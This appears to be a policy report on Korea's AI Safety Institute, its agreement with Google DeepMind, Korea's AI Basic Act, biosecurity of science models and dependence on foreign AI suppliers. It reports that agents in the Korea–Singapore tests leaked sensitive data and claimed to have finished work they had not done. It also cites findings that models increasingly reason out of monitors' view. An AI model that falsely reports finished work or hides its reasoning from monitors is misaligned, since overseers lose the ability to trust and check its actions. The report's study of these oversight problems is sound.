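The AISI opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024, as a follow-up to that year's Seoul summit. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, said at the opening that it would help Korean companies reduce risks "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024)). The ministry enforces Korea's AI law, while the institute evaluates models, studies policy and develops safety technology.

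The Korean institute is very small for this work. In October, ZDNet Korea compared it with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), using figures that the Korean ministry and institute had given to the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon.

| | Korean AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 6 evaluators | More than 100 |
| Budget for 2026 | 8.9 billion won | About 121.6 billion won |
| Computing | 5 GPU servers | National computing resources |

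The Korean institute is also part of ETRI, which limits its control over hiring and money. Lee wants to amend the law to make the institute independent. K-Moonshot strengthens his case, because ETRI is helping to build Korea's AI scientist, and the institute would be judging its parent organisation's work if it tested that system.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to escape human oversight among the risks that need national attention. The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every 12 days, which leaves little time to study any of them in depth. In May it published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but almost no results. The main exception is Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao.

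The institute promised in June to publish more, unless a company objects. It had just released its first detailed report, which covered tests run with Singapore's safety institute to see whether AI agents leak data. Agents that were good at their tasks still sometimes sent sensitive information to the wrong place, and some claimed to have finished work without running the necessary tools. The report identified the models only by letters, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini was one of them.

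### Access before release

As of August, the AISI had never evaluated a model before its release, the ministry confirmed to Money Today. Korea also had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive unreleased models, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry did not say whether it would create such a channel.

DeepMind does give other governments this kind of access. It takes part in prelaunch evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK AISI also receives new models from leading developers before release, and in October its researchers were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

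Testing an AI model before launch gives its developer time to strengthen safeguards or delay the release. If the risks are found later, attackers may already be using the model. The UK AISI, for example, tested an OpenAI model before launch on a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a security expert about 20 hours.

Britain also has a research agreement with DeepMind. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data, joint publications and work on named topics, including how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Korean agreement has no published equivalent, though the ministry could reasonably ask for the same terms.

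With six evaluators, the Korean institute could not repeat everything the British one does. It would contribute most by testing what others are likely to miss, such as whether Gemini refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean.

In June, ZDNet Korea described the work with DeepMind only as continuing talks. In September, it reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint body to set common rules for testing advanced models and responding to accidents, perhaps by early 2027. If the three companies settle these rules first, the AISI may have little influence over them.

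Kim also wants Korea to volunteer if the United States and China need a third country to evaluate their models. This is still only an idea, and the institute would have to convince China that its agreements with three American developers did not affect its judgment.

### What Google had already promised

Google's announcement relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Samsung Electronics and Naver, accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds for risks it considers intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

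The commitments are voluntary. Companies promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in their assessments, but did not promise to include them. Google could therefore keep these promises without ever giving the AISI a model.

DeepMind's own procedure is its Frontier Safety Framework, first published shortly before the summit. The third version, from September 2025, works as follows, though later revisions may differ in detail:

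1. DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody added protections. They cover areas such as biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.
2. It tests its models regularly, with warning thresholds set low enough to leave time to respond.
3. If a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind strengthens security against theft of the model and adds safeguards against misuse.
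4. Before release, it reviews a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If a new Gemini model could give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, DeepMind would have to show that its safeguards reliably block such help before offering the model to the public. But DeepMind chooses the capability levels that trigger this requirement, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own argument for the safeguards is good enough. It aims to inform "appropriate" governments about serious unmitigated risks, which leaves it free to decide whether Korea's government is one of them.

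Google recently introduced a safety evaluation method that keeps test content from reaching developers in advance, since a model that has seen the questions can pass from memory. It also strengthened safeguards before making a new model generally available, according to 김 (2026) in *구글·오픈AI·앤트로픽, 신모델 안전 확보 제각각*. Both steps are useful, but outsiders still can't check the results without access.

### What Korean law requires

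Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a model falls under the rules for the most advanced AI only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could have widespread and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights.

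The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and update the assessments every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development and business teams. The developer must inform the ministry of a serious safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and submit further reports within 7 and 15 days. It must also give the ministry documentation of its safety measures within three months of determining that the model qualifies.

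At 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, all of the roughly 8,250 GPUs that the ministry planned for science would need about 140 days to reach the threshold. In September 2025 the ministry knew of no model that had reached it, Asia Business Daily reported. Models have grown since then, but it is unknown whether the ministry now considers any version of Gemini to have reached it.

Penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The ministry can still order a company to correct a problem. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must also appoint a local representative, but Google already has offices in Seoul.

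The Act's rules for advanced AI probably don't cover DeepMind's scientific models, because models such as AlphaFold and AlphaGenome take far less computing power to train than the largest language models. The Act also has rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, medical devices and nuclear facilities. CSET's translation of the Act's opening, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), does not list scientific research among these areas.

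A Korean laboratory could therefore use AlphaGenome to choose experiments without having to meet either set of duties. A hospital that relied on AlphaGenome's scores to treat patients might come under the high-impact rules. A Korean team that built Gemini into a high-impact system could itself take on a developer's duties.

The memorandum adds no enforceable duties, but it gives the AISI access to DeepMind's safety researchers, which the law does not. That access could be most valuable for the scientific tools that the law barely covers, if the two sides include them in their joint research.

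### Could someone misuse the biology models?

Biology models raise this question because they can be used for good or harm. A model that predicts how a change to a virus affects its proteins can help scientists prepare a vaccine, but it could also help someone look for a more dangerous virus. General models such as Gemini raise a different concern because they can explain laboratory methods and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed.

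The risk varies between DeepMind's tools. AlphaGenome was trained on human and mouse DNA, so it is not designed to predict how a virus would behave. A person using AlphaFold would still have to decide what to make and then make it. AI co-scientist is closer to the second concern because it proposes whole lines of research. Gottweis and colleagues gave it automatic safety checks on research goals and hypotheses. If ETRI ran a copy of the published design on a Korean model, it would have to retest those checks.

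*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence on beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not significant.

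This is somewhat reassuring, but only about nine people in the whole trial finished, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in December 2026, and it did not examine how much AI helps a trained biologist.

Developers can remove data on dangerous organisms before they train a model. In October 2026, UK AISI found that this worked well for protein models whose weights anyone can download, with little damage to their other abilities. But someone may be able to undo the protection by training the model further on the missing data. This matters for KAIST's planned release of K-Fold, because its developers can't withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it.

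### Who watches a laboratory run by AI?

The novice trial could be less reassuring if K-Moonshot builds its planned self-driving laboratories. Most participants failed at practical work even with AI advice, but robots could do much of that work for novices. An automated laboratory therefore needs to control who may submit experiments and which organisms and chemicals the robots may use.

People also can't inspect every step. If a laboratory ran 200 experiments a day, checking each for ten minutes would take a scientist more than 33 hours. It would be more practical for scientists to approve the goal, materials and limits in advance. Separate software would then stop any experiment outside those limits, and a person would approve unusual requests.

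The software should not rely on the AI's account of what it has done. In the tests with Singapore, agents had already reported work they had not done. In December 2026, the UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Records from the robots and instruments would be harder for an agent to get wrong, if it could not edit them.

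The ministry's account of the memorandum includes no specific safeguards for NAIS or K-Moonshot, and it is unknown whether either has published its own. The planned consultation with the National Intelligence Service on data transfers could help prevent leaks, but it would not stop a laboratory from running a dangerous experiment using data it already had.

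## Does the partnership make Korea dependent on Google?

The partnership has not made Korea dependent on Google so far. Korean laboratories can stop using DeepMind's tools at any time, and the published accounts include no government promise to buy anything from Google. Dependence could grow if ETRI and KISTI build Korea's AI scientist around Google's software. Korea already depends far more on American chips, including for the AI models intended to make it independent.

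### Korean models and borrowed tools

Under the February strategy, Korea's own foundation model is to be the common base for scientific models in fields such as biology, materials and batteries. For the AI scientist mission, the Ministry of Science and ICT also wants an independent Korean model that can interpret the text, images and data in scientific papers. But the plan for that mission also calls for bringing in private companies' technology while Korea develops something better. The two aims are compatible as long as the borrowed tools are temporary, but those tools could work so well that nobody wants to pay for a replacement.

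The conflict affects some DeepMind tools more than others. AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext are specialised networks, and a laboratory can use them alongside any Korean language model. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve run on Gemini, so adopting them would mean using Google's main model for work that the ministry wants a Korean model to do. These are the two tools officials were discussing in May.

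### Korea's own models in late 2026

The government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The project is a knockout competition that began with five teams, and in August the ministry cut the field to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each team receives about 1,000 GPUs for six months, worth roughly 40 billion won (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

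Motif Technologies, the team that lost in August, had the best score on an international index that combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Its model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation. If the ministry converted the scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG became a 4-point lead in the evaluation. The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done less well on usability.

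Usability is a sensible test for a model that offices and factories will use, but it is less relevant to K-Moonshot. The nine tests include scientific coding and reasoning about physics, so the eliminated model may be a better base for scientific models than the three that remain. One combined score isn't enough to establish this, but if Motif agreed, NAIS could train all four models on the same materials data and compare the results.

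The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). By then, the ministry will also be starting a much larger project.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier project

Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government and Korean companies took Anthropic's Mythos model, unveiled in April, as a sign that competition in AI had entered a new phase. The ministry therefore plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a separate "frontier AI" project from March 2027. It will buy equity instead of giving grants so that the public can share in any returns, and companies will have to match the investment.

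Ryu said Korea could aim to use this money to come close to China's best open models, but called it unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). Korean scientists can already download open Chinese models, so a Korean model of similar quality would mainly add control. Korea could decide what data to train it on, inspect how its developers made it, and keep improving it if foreign companies stopped releasing theirs.

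Some experts doubt the plan. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also warns against paying twice for the same data.

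Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the project's total cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and feared it would give one group of companies an exclusive privilege. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the two finalists. It switched to an open call and equity investment to avoid favouring particular firms, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

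Even a successful Korean model would depend on a foreign supplier. 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that the budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. That is more than four fifths of the government's investment. Foreign investors might also own part of the project, since Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow them.

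The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. At the end of 2026, a team building one of K-Moonshot's scientific models does not know which Korean model will be its base. It could start with one of the three remaining models and have to switch to another within a year or two, which makes Google's finished tools more tempting.

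### What K-Moonshot offers companies, and whether Google qualifies

The strategy proposes several incentives for companies that join K-Moonshot:

- priority use of national research data, large experimental facilities and national GPUs;
- support for research projects, and priority as partners in later trials and commercial projects;
- help with the cost of subscriptions to companies' services;
- priority in using the results, and a share of the intellectual property.

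The strategy does not give the size of that share or explain how the ministry would balance a company's claim against those of the institute and its scientists.

It also doesn't specify whether foreign companies qualify. The ministry planned to approach mainly Korean companies but left the list open. A company would express interest, submit a letter of intent and then sign a memorandum with the ministry. Google has signed a memorandum and may be eligible for the incentives, but the published accounts don't mention a letter of intent or any incentives granted to Google.

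Google has little need for Korea's GPUs because it designs its own AI chips. It would benefit more from data, especially data from equipment that few countries have, such as the fusion device KSTAR. It would also benefit more from the subscription support if the ministry used it to pay for Google's services.

Spending public money that way would meet resistance. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to become the "first customer" of Korean AI companies, which often struggle to find buyers because they have no sales record. 김 (2026) reported his argument in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, the day after the budget passed. Each public laboratory that subscribes to a Google tool is one fewer early customer for a Korean rival. This matters most where a rival already exists, such as K-Fold for AlphaFold 3. Refusing to pay for a DNA model like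 AlphaGenome would not help any Korean company until one had a similar model to sell.

### Losing access, or paying more

Ko, Ryu and the other Koreans quoted here were discussing national AI policy, not the DeepMind memorandum, but several of their arguments also apply to the memorandum.

Ryu described a competitive Korean model as a strategic asset for national security. A country without one has to rely on companies that can withhold their best models, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. The April memorandum offers no known protection against this.

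If Google withdrew a tool, the effect on a laboratory would depend on whether the laboratory had its own copy. A laboratory that has downloaded AlphaGenome or WeatherNext 2 could continue its research with that copy, though the copy would slowly become outdated. Laboratories use AI co-scientist and WeatherNext 3 through Google's cloud, so work that relies on them could stop the day Google withdrew them.

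A price rise is more likely than a sudden withdrawal. Google's offer to European researchers in October gives a rough idea of the possible cost. Up to 200 scientists will share 3 million dollars in cloud credits, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is 15,000 dollars each if all the places are filled. If a tenth of the 16,000 specialists at Korea's government-funded institutes used as much, the bill would be 24 million dollars, or about 32 billion won. This is roughly what the ministry plans to spend in 2027 on its two main AI drug projects. Korea could afford it, but would have to take the money from something else.

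ETRI can limit the risk through its design of the Korean AI scientist. If the platform accepts hypotheses from any model in the same format and keeps its own record of every hypothesis and result, ETRI could replace AI co-scientist without rebuilding the rest. If those records are stored in Google's system, ETRI would lose them by leaving, including the record of what has already failed, which the next model would need.

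### Data, discoveries and people

AlphaFold is a strong example of public data improving a company's product. It was developed using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured protein structures that began at the U.S. government's Brookhaven laboratory. *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, which Kohli and Lue wrote for DeepMind, describes the archive as "crucial" to that development. It also reports that more than three million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database, so the public received a great deal in return. But DeepMind later barred companies from using AlphaFold 3 commercially, even though scientists had made the archive free for everyone.

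Korea could face the same outcome with data that are not yet public. For the frontier project, the government plans to spend 800 billion won on about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, or about 0.8 won per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text or other data that a model processes. At that price, an institute that gave Google a billion tokens of equally good data would be giving away about 800 million won worth of data. Rare experimental data could be worth much more.

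Ko wants the government to provide standard contracts and security systems so that smaller companies can share data without exposing trade secrets. The same approach would suit the 23 institutes, because few have the lawyers to negotiate with Google on their own. A standard contract could let DeepMind's models analyse Korean data but forbid Google to train on that data, or allow training in exchange for free use of the resulting model. The ministry has published no such terms for the memorandum, and NAIS's own rules on moving data were written for Korean institutes.

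Ownership of discoveries is equally unsettled. In the frontier project, the government chose equity so that taxpayers would share in the profits. Published accounts of the DeepMind agreement contain no similar principle, and the strategy promises intellectual property to companies, which could conflict with one. A Korean team would have a strong case for keeping the whole patent if Google supplied only a tool that anyone can buy, but a weaker case if Google's researchers had helped design the experiments.

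The loss of staff is harder to judge. Kim Kee-Eung, who heads a national AI research center and teaches at KAIST, worries that the race to catch up will leave too little support for young researchers and students. DeepMind would want these people as interns, and Google can offer them computing power that few Korean universities have. Neither side has published a limit on hiring interns afterwards. But a handful of interns leaving would make little difference to the country, and some would return with skills Korea needs. The risk would be greater at NAIS, where losing two or three experienced AI engineers could delay a project by months.

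### The case for accepting Google's help

Ryu's own assessment supports working with Google. If Korea can't expect to match the leading American companies, its scientists will often need American tools to do the best work. Waiting for the frontier project's model would also leave less time to meet K-Moonshot's goal of doubling research productivity by 2030, since the project starts in March 2027 and must then train the model.

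Small laboratories also have a financial reason to use existing AI services. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chairman of Korea's IT services association, argues that the state should help smaller companies use such services because developing their own costs too much. The same argument applies to a biology group with five members.

Most Korean scientists could use DeepMind's biology models before April, so the memorandum may have added little to their access. The value of the training is unproven.

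The memorandum could be most useful as one of several agreements. A government with other suppliers can refuse a bad offer from Google, and Korea has signed with many technology companies in 2026. But these companies mostly supply different things.

### The ministry's other partners

The ministry's partnership with the American chip maker AMD is the clearest attempt to reduce dependence on one company. The two will explore computer systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean AI chips to avoid tying Korea to a single vendor. AMD also plans an AI center in Korea and may give researchers computing power, software and advice for AI in science. Much of the announcement is worded in terms of what the partners will "explore", as Google's was, but AMD and the ministry plan a steering committee with working groups to review progress.

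Nvidia is the vendor Korea is trying to depend on less, yet its role is growing quickly. In July, it announced a joint laboratory with KAIST for AI agents and committed to fund and train Korean researchers for several years. It is also planning a center with Seoul National University that would cover AI for science. Nvidia, the internet company Naver and the investor Brookfield will expand a data center in Sejong to hold about 100,000 GPUs, ten times as many as the government's frontier project, according to Nvidia. These agreements are with universities and companies, not the science ministry.

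The KAIST laboratory is more definite than anything DeepMind has announced with a Korean university. Nvidia is also bringing its open Nemotron models, which KAIST can adapt and run on its own machines. These could replace Gemini in some research agents, though a group that runs them on Nvidia's chips would be replacing Google with another American supplier.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined President Lee on stage at a summit in San Francisco in July. Korea's June agreements with the two companies concerned safety and security. Neither agreement is known to provide Korean scientists with research tools, so they give Korea little leverage in negotiating with Google over AI co-scientist. But if ETRI designed its platform to work with any language model, OpenAI and Anthropic could compete with Google to supply one.

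Korea's strongest bargaining position may come from its memory chips rather than its research. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, said in San Francisco that his company could not have invented today's AI supercomputers without the high-bandwidth memory invented in Korea. Hassabis made a similar point about Korean chips in April. But SK hynix and Samsung sell that memory, and the science ministry can't easily hold back their sales to get better terms for a biology laboratory.

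### What DeepMind offered other governments

DeepMind has made larger or more precise promises elsewhere. The table compares what the partners announced. Kahn (2025) described the British agreement in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*. Kohli and Lue describe DeepMind's part in the American Genesis Mission, a model for K-Moonshot.

| | South Korea, April 2026 | United Kingdom, December 2025 | United States, December 2025 | European Union, October 2026 |
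|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | To explore uses of DeepMind's tools | Priority access to AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext | Early access for 17 national laboratories, starting with AI co-scientist | Direct access for up to 200 researchers, including to AlphaFold 3 |
| Money | No sum published | No payments in the joint safety research; no sum given for the rest | No sum given | $3 million in shared cloud credits |
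| Facilities | AI Campus in Seoul, due in 2026 | Automated materials laboratory, due in 2026 | None announced | None announced |
| Safety terms | Joint research and talks on testing | Joint research with UK AISI on three named topics | None in DeepMind's announcement | None reported |
| Results so far | No joint project known | Unknown | AI co-scientist offered from the first day; discoveries unknown | Unknown |

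Korea obtained a few things that the other announcements lack, including internships, advice on a national AI scientist and, according to the ministry, a working group with a fixed meeting schedule. These could give Korea more influence over the work than a share of the credits will give a European scientist. But they all depend on what the two sides do next, whereas the American laboratories could begin using AI co-scientist on the day of the announcement.

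Britain received the most valuable facility, a planned laboratory where robots are to make and examine hundreds of materials a day. They will search for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, and other materials. K-Moonshot's goals also include self-driving laboratories for materials, and DeepMind's experience would help. But Kahn reports that Gemini will direct the British laboratory's research, so British scientists could find it very difficult to replace Google. Korea received less than Britain, and for now it can leave its partnership with Google more easily.

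The British agreement also shows that an institution can become dependent. UK AISI both tests DeepMind's models and does research with the company, which could make it reluctant to publish bad results. When Fortune asked about this, William Isaac, DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not directly address the institute's objectivity. He said that the research was separate from the institute's other dealings with DeepMind and that the results would be public. Korea's much smaller safety institute will need the same separation if its talks with DeepMind lead to joint work.

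The European offer is the smallest but has the clearest terms. Google supplies the tools and credits, and the European Commission chooses the researchers, so Google can't direct its help only to the fields that interest it commercially. Korea could ask for the same arrangement, with NST choosing which projects receive DeepMind's tools.

The ministry could also reasonably ask DeepMind to offer the 23 government-funded institutes an access program like the one it already offers 17 American laboratories. Korean scientists could then use its tools before the campus opens. The ministry could ask for a fixed price after any free period and a year's notice before Google withdraws a tool, so that laboratories have time to finish their experiments and move to another system.
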